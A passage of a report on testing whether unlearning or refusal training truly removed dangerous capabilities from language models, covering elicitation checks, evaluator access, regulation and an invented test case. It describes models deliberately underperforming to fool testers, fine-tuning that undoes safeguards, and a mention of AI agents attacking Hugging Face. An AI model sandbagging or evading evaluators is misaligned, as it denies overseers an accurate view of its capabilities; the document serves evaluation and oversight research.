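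Scoring each treated model on the 1,273 WMDP biology questions adds at least 1,273 forward passes to every row, which makes the totals for the methods that use little compute proportionally closer. The gradient-guided searches still use much more compute than those methods. They were among the most effective prompt methods, but fine-tuning recovered more of the suppressed capability with less compute.

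### How hard the tester has to try

The result of a fine-tuning check depends on the material, the settings and the number of attempts. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that treatments such as NPO, which lower the probability of the answers, generally hold up better against later training on the forgotten subject, while treatments such as RMU, which disrupt the activations, hold up better against training on unrelated material. Kaleem's results on Qwen3 fit this pattern, since fine-tuning on some of the forgotten people recovered more after RMU than after NPO. An assessor who doesn't know which treatment the developer used should try both kinds of material.

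*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of attempts matters. It tested nine ways of undoing refusal training, mostly fine-tuning, on 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, with 40 trials for each combination of model and method. It graded replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were, and kept only trials in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model reached at least 0.74.

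The limit on damage was necessary. Without it, the search on one Qwen3-8B model selected a version whose general score had fallen from 59% to 18%. Such a model might comply with every request but give useless answers, so its high grade would be weak evidence of its capabilities.

Hossain and colleagues also adjusted a defence called Booster to withstand a weak form of fine-tuning. On Qwen3-8B, the adjusted defence cut the grade after weak fine-tuning from 0.56 to 0.07, but full-strength fine-tuning still raised the grade to 0.82 or more. An assessor who tried only the weak fine-tuning would have concluded that the safeguard worked. These experiments don't cover unlearning, and the grade doesn't measure whether the answers were correct.

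### Spotting deliberate underperformance

In the exercise that Taylor and colleagues ran, the testers received five models without knowing which ones underperformed. Two underperformed on some tasks. The other three were honest, but the opposing team had given two of them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to mislead the testers.

In 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, the testers classified one of the five correctly. They suspected all three honest models and judged one of the two underperforming models honest. After another 80 person-hours with permission to train, they classified two correctly, one fewer than if they had called every model honest.

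| Method | Underperforming models | Honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the models' answers | Missed one, moderate suspicion of the other | Frequent false alarms |
| Prompts meant to raise performance | Missed one, flagged the other | Frequent false alarms |
| Linear probes for deception | Found one, no usable result on the other | False alarms on two |
| Fine-tuning on one correct answer to the same task | Found one during the exercise and the other in a later test | Some false gains |
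| Fine-tuning on a different task | Worked only on the model that underperformed broadly | Gains in the honest comparison model too |

Training the models not to refuse did not raise either underperformer's score. The model that the testers cleared had learned to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural.

One correct example of the task brought out the full performance of both underperforming models, but it also raised an honest model's score on difficult science questions by 10 points. This is a serious problem for a tester who wants to accuse a model of underperforming, but it matters less to one who wants to know what the model can do, because she needs the higher score regardless of why the first was lower.

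A gain can still overstate how much ability was hidden. One underperforming model gained about 35 points on security puzzles after a single example, but only 13 when the testers' opponents supplied its password. Some of the 35 points therefore came from ordinary improvement. Taylor and colleagues also warn that ten models across two games are too few for a reliable error rate.

### The checks side by side

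In the table, a positive means the check appears to recover the capability, and a negative means it doesn't. The costs assume about 1,000 questions and a model with 8 billion parameters, and exclude the time needed to write the questions. The ratings for probes, fine-tuning and answer probabilities draw partly on models with known contents. The evidence for prefilling and repeated sampling is thinner, so those ratings rely more on reasoning about how the checks work.

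| Check | What it finds | What it misses | Cost | A positive | A negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording and translating | Suppression tied to certain words or languages | Suppression that covers the whole subject | Very little computing | Strong if the answer is hard to guess | Weak |
| Examples in the prompt | Refusals and problems with answer format | Most unlearning, and locks trained to withstand examples | 0.1 to 50 million tokens | Strong with examples from another topic, otherwise needs a reference | Weak |
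| Prefilled answers | Refusals that affect only the opening words | Treatments that lower the answer's own probability or disrupt activations | One short answer per question and opening | Strong if the opening adds no information | Fair for simple refusal training, weak after unlearning |
| Repeated sampling | Right answers that are possible but rare | Answers with almost no probability, and models that write gibberish | About 20 million tokens, plus marking | Fair, and only against a reference | Weak |
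| Answer probabilities | Answers more or less probable than in a never-taught model | Facts hidden by a developer who matched the reference | About 11,000 short passes | Strong above the reference, but below it may show only that training targeted the answer | Weak |
| Linear probes and the logit lens | Knowledge that earlier layers still compute | Knowledge that the weights hold but the activations don't show | Minutes of computing | Strong against a reference and shuffled labels | Weak, especially after NPO or RMU |
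| Fine-tuning on material without the answers | Suppression that affects many facts in the same way | Facts that the treatment hid one by one | About three GPU-hours | Strong if the reference gains much less | Fair if the tester searched the settings and the model still works |
| Relearning speed | Knowledge that remains in the weights, even if other checks miss it | Knowledge in models trained to relearn slowly, or badly damaged | About eight GPU-hours, plus the reference | Strong once general learning speed is ruled out | The best available, but not proof |
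| Compression and pruning | Suppression that depends on small changes to the weights | Large or concentrated changes | About two GPU-hours, including noise | Strong if the reference doesn't gain as much | Weak |
| Noise in the weights | Some underperformance that a prompt has induced | Most underperformance that comes from training | Included above | Fair if it recurs across random seeds | Very weak |

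## What access each check requires

The checks that recovered the most capability in these comparisons change a model's weights, which few outside assessors can do. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, evaluators usually can question a model but not examine its activations or weights, and have days rather than weeks to do so.

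### Five levels of access

At the lowest level of access, the assessor can only send questions and read the answers. Any customer can do this, but customers' questions pass through the developer's filters, and usage limits may leave too few answers for a reliable score. Some developers also let evaluators read the model's raw reasoning, which can help distinguish a refusal from an inability.

At the second level of access, the evaluator can also change the sampling settings, write the opening of the model's answer, and read the probability the model assigns to text she supplies.

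The third level of access is a fine-tuning interface. The evaluator uploads training examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on its own computers, and the evaluator queries that copy without access to its weights.

At the fourth level, she can read the model's activations and, ideally, change them. At the fifth, she has the weights and can run every check herself. Anyone can do this with an open model, though Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release did not include changing the weights or activations.

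Charnock and colleagues use three broader classes. Black-box access lets the evaluator ask questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds probabilities, control of sampling, a limited view of activations, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. White-box access adds gradients (which show how changing each weight would change the result), full control of activations, and fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator chooses. The five levels are more useful here because grey-box access includes both probabilities and fine-tuning, which support very different conclusions.

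### What has to come with the model

For most checks the assessor also needs the original model, which the developer will often have saved before the treatment. If the developer filtered the training data instead, no original exists.

The evaluator should also ask the developer to switch off the filters on questions and answers, and to provide a "helpful-only" version, which is trained to answer any request. If that version answers well and the released one refuses, refusal training explains the low score. She also needs to know how the developer made the helpful-only version. If it was built from a copy of the model saved before unlearning, its success is not evidence of what the weights still contain after unlearning.

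Assuming that each level of access includes the ones before it, the table shows which checks each level allows and what else each check needs. Real interfaces don't always meet this assumption. For example, a service may offer fine-tuning without probabilities.

| Check | Questions | Sampling, probabilities, prefilling | Fine-tuning interface | Activations | Weights | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
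| Rewording and translating | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Original |
| Examples in the prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Original, and a reference for same-topic examples |
| Repeated sampling | At fixed settings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Original and reference |
| Prefilled answers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Original and reference |
| Answer probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Original and reference |
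| Fine-tuning without the answers | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Original and reference |
| Relearning speed | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Forget data, original and reference |
| Probes and the logit lens | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Original and reference |
| Compression, pruning and noise | No | No | No | No | Yes | Original and reference |

At any level of access, a success shows that the model has the capability, but what an assessor can conclude from a failure depends on the level. If she can only ask the model questions, she can conclude only that none of the prompts she tried recovered the capability. If she can also control sampling and see probabilities, she can add that the model neither favours nor avoids the right answer compared with a reference.

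Fine-tuning is the first level of access that lets an assessor test for absence in the relearning sense. She can conclude that the treated model learned the material about as slowly as the reference, under the training that the developer allowed. Activations alone give weaker evidence, because Kaleem's probes found nothing in models that relearned quickly, so an assessor who can have only one should usually choose fine-tuning. With the weights, she can vary the training method and search the settings without asking anyone, so failing to recover the capability that way is the strongest evidence of absence she can get.

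### What outside evaluators have received

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints (copies saved during training) as well as the final release candidates. The groups it said it had worked with include the US and UK government institutes, the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers.

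OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the access outside evaluators had to GPT-5. Organisations testing it for cybersecurity and biological risks received versions with and without safeguards, and several others could read its raw reasoning. OpenAI does not mention giving any of them activations, weights or a way to fine-tune the model. The evaluators could therefore check whether refusals were hiding a capability, but probably not whether deeper changes to the model were.

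OpenAI itself fine-tuned gpt-oss, an open-weight model, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. It then asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI argues that few organisations outside the large developers have the infrastructure for such experiments. That is a fair point about large training runs, but not about the smallest fine-tuning checks, some of which use five or ten examples.

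Evaluators often have little time as well. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough to run prepared questions, but probably not to write new ones, search for good training settings and repeat the runs on reference models.

Evaluators sometimes receive documents instead of deeper access to a model. In 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Documents could also help with suppressed capabilities. If a developer disclosed which unlearning method it had used, an assessor would not have to guess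 which kind of fine-tuning is most likely to reverse it.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators and at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Appropriate access can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these to black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively, each of which gives more information about the model than the last. The state-of-the-art standard would then include fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, which would allow most of the checks in the table. This is their interpretation, and they expect that the standards may change.

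The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the office can request documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that evaluations can take place before release.

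Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission request access to a model for evaluation through an API (an interface that lets outside software use the model) or other appropriate technical means and tools, including source code. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Article doesn't mention fine-tuning, activations or weights, so it is unclear how far "appropriate technical means" extends. It leaves the detailed arrangements to implementing rules, which could settle whether an evaluator may train a copy of the model. If evaluators can't do so, an Article 92 evaluation could show that a capability is present but would provide only weak evidence that it is absent.

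The AI Office first used Article 91, a lesser power than evaluation, to send developers formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. One set asked about safety, security and independent evaluations. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can move on to an Article 92 evaluation. Mondaq's commentary presents such evaluations as something to expect but doesn't report that one has started. One could begin without the public knowing, because the Office might not publicise every step. A developer that obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

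The AI Office is also preparing for testing that gives evaluators closer access. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on evaluators who work inside a developer.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports such access on the grounds that outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release, although serious problems can arise much earlier. An evaluator who tests only the final version also has no original model to compare it with.

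On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, the team has six people, and Anthropic cannot veto publication, though it can ask METR to black out information in certain agreed categories. The team cannot see user data, legal material or details of the models' architecture. Withholding architecture details could make it harder to use probes, because reading a model's activations reveals how many layers it has and how wide they are.

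Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and the two already run a joint business group. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) cites an open letter by a group of evaluators arguing against such commercial ties.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. The terms below come from the assessors' and OpenAI's announcements, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length.

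| Assessor | Subject | Reported access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints and training data |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models | Questioning checkpoints from the run, with transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of how models behave | Six weeks on site, with a handful of models and their raw reasoning |
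| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Analysis of the models' internal workings |

None of these assessments mainly tests whether unlearning worked. METR's access to checkpoints is still relevant, because a checkpoint saved before a treatment can serve as the original model. Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals but report mainly to OpenAI's staff.

Critics argue that these terms fall short of Altman's promise. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessors can't see OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo Research needs OpenAI's involvement before it has substantive conversations with staff who are not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says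 in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Transluce's terms also limit what the public can learn. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. To judge a finding of no hidden capability, readers need to know, for example, whether the assessor asked to fine-tune the model and was refused.

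### Deep access without handing over the weights

An assessor can work on site, using the developer's computers under its supervision. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists a secure on-site environment among its protocols. On-site work can support every check in the table if the developer allows it, but it takes staff time on both sides, and visits can be short. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had only six days on site.

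A remote interface can offer much of the same access. The assessor sends an instruction, such as "train a probe on these questions at layer 20", and the developer's servers run it and return the result, so the weights never leave those servers. Secure enclaves run the computation in protected hardware, which can also keep each side's material hidden from the other. Charnock and colleagues consider such privacy-preserving tools promising but not yet efficient enough for reliable use on large computations.

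Developers can also run the tests themselves to an outside assessor's specification. Compression suits this well, because the developer can round the weights to four bits and let the assessor question the compressed model as she would any other. To be able to check the work, she should fix the procedure beforehand, keep the test questions to herself and ask for the records of every run, including failed ones. When outsiders reviewed OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss, OpenAI published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the others. This makes the review easier to judge, but the review is still weaker evidence than a test whose outcome the developer couldn't predict.

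### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving outside evaluators access. A model's output probabilities can reveal details of its architecture, and access to activations and gradients can help someone reconstruct parts of the weights. A helpful-only model could assist a malicious evaluator with a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Supervising outsiders also takes time from staff who may be busy preparing a release.

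Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, records of everything an auditor does, and access limited to what the task requires. Standard terms would shorten negotiations, and a single contact person would reduce the load on other staff. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cool-off periods, which address the worry about rivals.

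The comparison with other industries is less convincing for model weights. An auditor who leaks a document does limited damage, but leaked weights let anyone run the model indefinitely, and the developer can't take them back. This is mainly an argument against copying the weights to an assessor's computers, and a much weaker one against letting her fine-tune a copy on the developer's own servers. For probes, the developer could return only scores, such as the probe's accuracy at each layer, instead of raw activations. This would reveal less about the model, but the assessor would need another way to confirm that the probe had run correctly.

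### When the developer controls the fine-tuning

A fine-tuning interface lets an assessor run the most informative checks, but the developer still controls the training. The developer may discard some of her examples as hazardous, cap the number of examples or training steps, fix the learning rate, or retrain the model to refuse afterwards. Any of these could make a suppressed capability look absent.

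These limits don't weaken the evidence from a successful attempt. Che and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples undid GPT-3.5's safeguards. OpenAI never released that model's weights, so the training must have gone through an interface the company controlled. Developers may have tightened their filters since then.

Failures are harder to interpret. A cap on training can hide most of the difference between a treated model and its reference. In the earlier invented example, the treated model needed 200 examples to reach the target and the reference needed 8,000. If the interface allowed only 1,000 examples, the assessor could conclude only that the relearning ratio is at least 5, when it is 40. If it allowed only 100, neither model would reach the target and she could not calculate a ratio.

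An evaluator can test for a data filter by planting invented facts in her training material. Suppose she adds one to each of 100 harmless documents and 100 technical documents on the treated subject. After fine-tuning, the model reproduces 90 of the facts from the harmless documents but only 20 from the technical ones. A filter may have removed more than three-quarters of the technical documents.

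However, a treatment like RMU could give the same result without a filter, because it disrupts the model's processing of technical text. She should send the same file through the interface for the original model. If the original also learns only about 20 of the facts, a filter is the likelier explanation, though facts may also be harder to learn from technical text. If it learns nearly all of them, the treatment is probably responsible.

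Planted facts won't reveal every limit of a fine-tuning interface. The interface might train on all of an evaluator's documents, but at a learning rate too low to recover anything beyond the planted facts. She can test for this by using a password-locked model as a control, but the developer has to load it into the same interface.

A developer that wanted to deceive an evaluator could still treat the control model differently from the model being tested, or treat question-and-answer data from the evaluator's account differently from other customers' data. This would be harder to do unnoticed if the evaluator asked for training records and ran some jobs through an ordinary customer account.

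If customers can fine-tune the model only through the interface used in the check, and under the same limits, a check that fails to recover the capability is useful evidence that customers couldn't recover it with similar effort. It isn't evidence about what would happen if the developer relaxed the limits or someone stole the weights.

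## Writing the checks into a regulatory testing protocol

Rules in the EU and several American states require, or soon will require, developers of advanced AI to assess their models and report the results. But neither the EU's Code of Practice nor the main provisions of the California and Illinois laws require a developer to find out whether a treatment removed a capability or only hid it.

### What the rules require now

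The EU's Code is the most specific. Its safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, commits developers who sign it to elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. Appendix 3.2 requires these methods to minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, including sandbagging. It lists fine-tuning, prompt engineering, tools and more computing time per answer as possible methods. At a minimum, a developer must match what a relevant malicious user could elicit.

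The glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of "the model". A developer that tests such a version will probably find a capability whether the released version's safeguards removed it or hid it. Which one happened matters when the developer argues that the released version is safe because a treatment worked.

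Appendix 3.3 covers part of that case. Signatories must test their safeguards under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, and the more their safety argument depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly they must test it. A fine-tuning attack is close to a relearning check, but the appendix doesn't call for a reference model that was never taught the capability. Without one, an assessor can't tell how much of a recovered score comes from capability the model had kept and how much from what it learned during the test.

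The Code exempts some models from outside evaluation if they are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model whose risks the developer has already judged acceptable. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on light-weight benchmarks. A model with a suppressed capability could meet that condition. The developer must also know of no difference that would materially raise the risk, but this gives little protection if nobody has looked for hidden capabilities.

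Developers' reports focus on ways to raise scores. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported with Appendix 3.2. One entry lists flexible limits on text length in cybersecurity tests, and results for five attempts per task in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk tests. These methods help show what a model can do, but they don't explain why it fails.

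US federal guidance is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft about automated benchmark tests of language models, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. An earlier draft, listed in NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), covers how developers should manage the risk of deliberate misuse of their models.

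The state laws require disclosure. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of its 2025 frontier AI law, makes large developers publish a framework that describes how they identify dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards and use third parties to assess whether the safeguards work. The section doesn't mention elicitation, so a developer could comply without trying to recover a capability it claims to have removed.

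Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that goes further than the others by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, these audits begin in 2028 and examine whether the developer has complied with the section on frameworks and reports. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer ran every test it had committed to in its framework, even if none of those tests could detect a suppressed capability.

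New York's law is probably similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three state laws as using the same core template. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports as common to the three, and identifies the yearly audit as new in Illinois.

California and Illinois also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that tests only with ordinary questions and then announces it has removed a dangerous capability might rely on that exception. That would be harder if a recognised standard specified the evidence needed to support a claim of removal.

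Such a standard might not need new legislation. The Code's signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions, and California and Illinois require developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a European standards body or NIST could write the standard.

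### What a standard has to fix

A testing protocol should first specify the claim being tested. Yoon and colleagues recommend checking what an unlearning claim guarantees and which reference model it relies on. They give the example of a request to forget Stephen King, which could cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the films. A developer's claim to have removed "hazardous biology" is just as ambiguous. To be testable, a claim must include the model version, the material removed, and a definition of absence, for instance that the model relearns the material about as slowly as a reference model that was never taught it.

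The standard then has to settle how the assessor tests the claim:

- **Reference and controls.** The assessor needs the original model, several never-taught references trained with different seeds, and control questions on retained and invented facts. She also needs at least one model in which she knows the capability is suppressed. If the developer can't provide a true reference, the standard should specify which substitutes are acceptable and in which direction each is likely to bias the result.
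- **Formats and languages.** She should ask for written answers as well as multiple-choice letters, in several languages that the original model handles well.
- **Budgets.** The standard should specify how many training examples, hours of computing and days of staff time each check receives.
- **Settings and seeds.** She should choose settings on separate questions and give the references the same search. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from a network of government AI institutes, covers elicitation experiments together with designing the protocol, before the steps for running the evaluation and tracking its results.
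- **Access.** The standard should list the required checks for each level of access. An assessor who can't fine-tune the model shouldn't be able to certify removal in the relearning sense, however many questions she asks.
- **Disagreements.** The assessor needs a rule for combining results before she sees any.

The rule for resolving disagreements between checks needs the most care, because they will often occur. Recovering a capability is stronger evidence than failing to recover it, so one confirmed recovery should outweigh any number of failed checks. But running more checks makes a false alarm more likely. If an assessor runs 20 independent checks and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Repeating any apparent recovery on fresh questions reduces this to about 5%.

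Repeated failures to elicit a capability can be weak evidence that it is absent, because checks of the same kind tend to miss the same capabilities. Suppose an assessor starts with a 90% probability that the capability is present and runs three prompt checks, each of which catches half of all hidden capabilities. If the checks fail independently, three failures lower the probability to 53%. If they all miss the same capabilities, it falls only to 82%. The prompt methods that Che and colleagues compared were closely correlated, so the true figure is probably closer to 82%.

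The assessor can then report one of three verdicts.

*Present* means that a check recovered the capability, the references gained much less from the same check, and the result held on new questions. The report should state how much effort the recovery took, because a capability that returns after one reworded question may call for a different response from one that returns only after fine-tuning.

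*Not found within a stated budget* means that every required check ran as planned, the treated model never clearly beat the references, and the checks found the capability in the model known to be hiding it. The verdict includes the budget because testing with a larger one might have found the capability.

*Undetermined* covers everything else, including tests with too little access, tests that missed the known hidden capability, and tests in which the treatment left the model too damaged to test. A regulator should not count this verdict as a pass.

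### An invented case

Suppose a developer fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on technical manuals, then applied unlearning to the manuals for one pump controller because they describe its security weaknesses. The developer claims that the released model would learn those manuals about as slowly as a model that had never read them. An assessor tests the claim on the developer's servers, with permission to change the weights.

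She doesn't need to ask about the weaknesses, because the same treatment should also have removed harmless details such as error codes and default settings. She writes 200 questions about those details and keeps the questions secret. She writes 100 more for choosing settings, and 200 control questions, half about manuals the model should remember and half about a controller that doesn't exist.

To make the reference models, she repeats the developer's fine-tuning three times without the pump manuals. She also makes a control model that certainly holds the facts by applying unlearning only to the upper layers of the original model. She then starts with the checks that take the least work and would stop at any clear, confirmed recovery of the facts.

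| Stage | Original | Treated | Three references | Known-hidden control | GPU-hours | Staff days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | – | – | – | – | 28 | 10 |
| 1. Reworded and translated questions, with and without examples | 86% | 9% | 5–7% | 10% | under 1 | 2 |
| 2. Best of 100 answers, plus answer probabilities | 94% | 17% | 13–16% | 18% | 1 | 2 |
| 3. Compression and pruning | 78% | 9% | 5–8% | 61% | under 1 | 1 |
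| 4. Fine-tuning without the answers | 88% | 17% | 8–11% | 74% | 12 | 3 |
| 5. Relearning: examples needed to reach 46% | 0 | 150 | 2,200–2,600 | 50 | 16 | 4 |

The first two stages find nothing in the treated model, but they also find almost nothing in the control model, which holds the facts, so their failure is very weak evidence that the treated model lacks them. Compression is more informative because it recovers the control model's answers but not the treated model's. The treated model may have lost the facts, or the developer may have used a treatment that survives compression.

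At stage 4 the treated model scores 17%, against 8–11% for the references. Each score has a standard error of two to three points, so the gap is suggestive but inconclusive. She moves on to relearning, with a target of 46%, halfway between the references' average score and the original's at stage 1.

The treated model reaches the target after 150 examples and the references after at least 2,200, a relearning ratio of about 15 or more. To check whether the treated model is just a faster learner, she teaches all the models a manual published after their training. The treated model needs 800 examples and the references 900 to 1,100, so general learning speed explains a factor of at most 1.4, leaving at least a tenfold difference. A second run with fresh questions gives a similar result, and she records the verdict *present*, noting that only training recovered the facts.

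If the treated model had needed 2,000 examples at stage 5, its small lead over the references would have been about what you would expect from its general learning speed. She would have reported *not found within a stated budget*, listing the examples, settings and seeds she used. If the developer had allowed only stages 1 and 2, the verdict would have been *undetermined*, because neither stage could find the facts in the control model.

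The whole test uses about 60 GPU-hours, or roughly $180 at $3 an hour, and 22 staff days. Two people could finish it within the 20 business days that the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations, but not in the week or less that some outside evaluators have had. For a model a hundred times larger, the computing might cost around $18,000. That assumes the developer taught the material during fine-tuning. If the model learned the material in pretraining instead, a true reference would cost far more, and the assessor would have to use a substitute.

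Some of these figures would differ in any real case, and the 46% target is only a measuring point. The cut-offs come from the references and controls, so testers would have to recalculate them for another model.

### Objections

A standard could set limits that no model can meet. Yang and Yeung's reference model, which was never taught the capability, failed their fixed limits in 44 of 45 cases, and a regulator that adopted similar limits would reject even a perfect removal. To prevent this, the assessor first tests the reference models and measures how much they differ from one another. If a reference fails, she must change the test before scoring the treated model.

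Statistical work at NIST is useful here too. Its report AI 800-3 analysed results from 22 language models on three benchmarks with models that estimate the difficulty of each question. In a simple version,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a_m-d_i,$$

where $p$ is the chance that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly, $a_m$ is the model's ability and $d_i$ is the question's difficulty. This helps when an assessor replaces her questions between tests, since a lower score on harder questions needn't mean that the model knows less.

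Training against the checks is a more serious problem. Yoon and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which researchers build methods to improve whatever a benchmark measures, so that "better unlearning" comes to mean more reliable suppression of particular answers. A published protocol would give developers the same incentive, and a licence or product launch would depend on the result. A developer could train against the checks without intending to cheat, simply by keeping the version that does best on the known tests.

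Keeping test questions secret is the simplest defence. NIST has begun a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that process images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Developers who sign the EU Code also agree not to store, analyse or train on outside evaluators' test runs without permission.

An assessor can check whether a developer has trained on her questions by reusing half of them in a later test and writing new questions for the rest. If a treated model answers 3% of the old questions and 25% of the new ones, while the reference models do equally well on both, the developer has probably trained on the old ones. Outsiders can't check the questions while they are secret, but they could do so later if the assessor published each set after retiring it.

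Keeping the test questions secret doesn't stop a developer from training against a type of check, as Dingeto did with a readout of activations. Rotating the methods makes this harder. Suppose a standard lists eight checks and a developer has prepared its model to pass six of them. If the assessor draws three at random after receiving the model, there is a 36% chance that she draws neither of the two remaining checks. Drawing five lowers that chance to 11%.

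Every draw of checks should include relearning where access allows, because it can find knowledge that all the other checks miss. But a developer can train a model to relearn slowly, and the test with new facts won't expose this if the model resists only the removed subject. The verdict may then be wrong, which is one reason "not found" does not mean "removed".

The list of checks will also need updating. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's chapter recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years. Unlearning methods change faster than that, so a standard should keep the procedure fixed and put the list of checks in an annex that can be revised more often.

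Another objection is that two laboratories could test the same model and disagree. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which developers often reported defences that withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers found that the best defences lasted only several hundred. Much of the difference may come from how hard each side tried, so the standard should specify the budgets and how testers search for settings.

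Laboratories should also test the same set of models without knowing which ones hide a capability. If one laboratory finds nine in ten of the hidden capabilities and another finds half, a "not found" result from the first is stronger evidence that a capability is absent. The Code requires safety margins that allow for under-elicitation, and these may take into account how accurate similar assessments have been. Comparisons between laboratories would provide that accuracy data.

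Tests that use hazardous material are harder to standardise. An assessor who retrains a model on a dangerous subject creates a dangerous model, even if she deletes it afterwards, and the training text could leak from any laboratory that holds it. The Code accepts proxy evaluations for classified material. Assessors can often use as proxies harmless details that the same treatment should have removed, such as the error codes in the invented case.

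But a developer could remove the harmless details more thoroughly than the dangerous ones, or less thoroughly. The fine-tuning gains that Che and colleagues measured on WMDP also only weakly predicted results on the UK institute's own questions. A few cleared laboratories could test both kinds of material on the same treated models to see how well results on one predict results on the other. Until they have done so for a subject, a verdict should name the proxy it relies on.

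Finally, a result may no longer hold after the developer updates the model. In several experiments, fine-tuning on ordinary text has restored supposedly removed knowledge, so a routine update could do the same by accident. The Code requires a new assessment before release if a deliberate change undermines the safety justification, and developers must generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. The California and Illinois laws require new disclosures when a developer substantially modifies a model, but each developer describes in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial.

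A verdict should apply only to the exact weights and compression that the assessor tested, and lapse after any further training. It should also lapse if the developer starts to offer fine-tuning to customers, who could then try the assessor's methods with more time and larger budgets.

The repeat test can be shorter if the developer applies the same update to the stored references, because the assessor can then go straight to relearning with fresh questions. In the invented case, that would take about four staff days instead of 22. If the developer has updated only the released model, the assessor can't separate the effect of the update from that of the original treatment, and has to build new references first.
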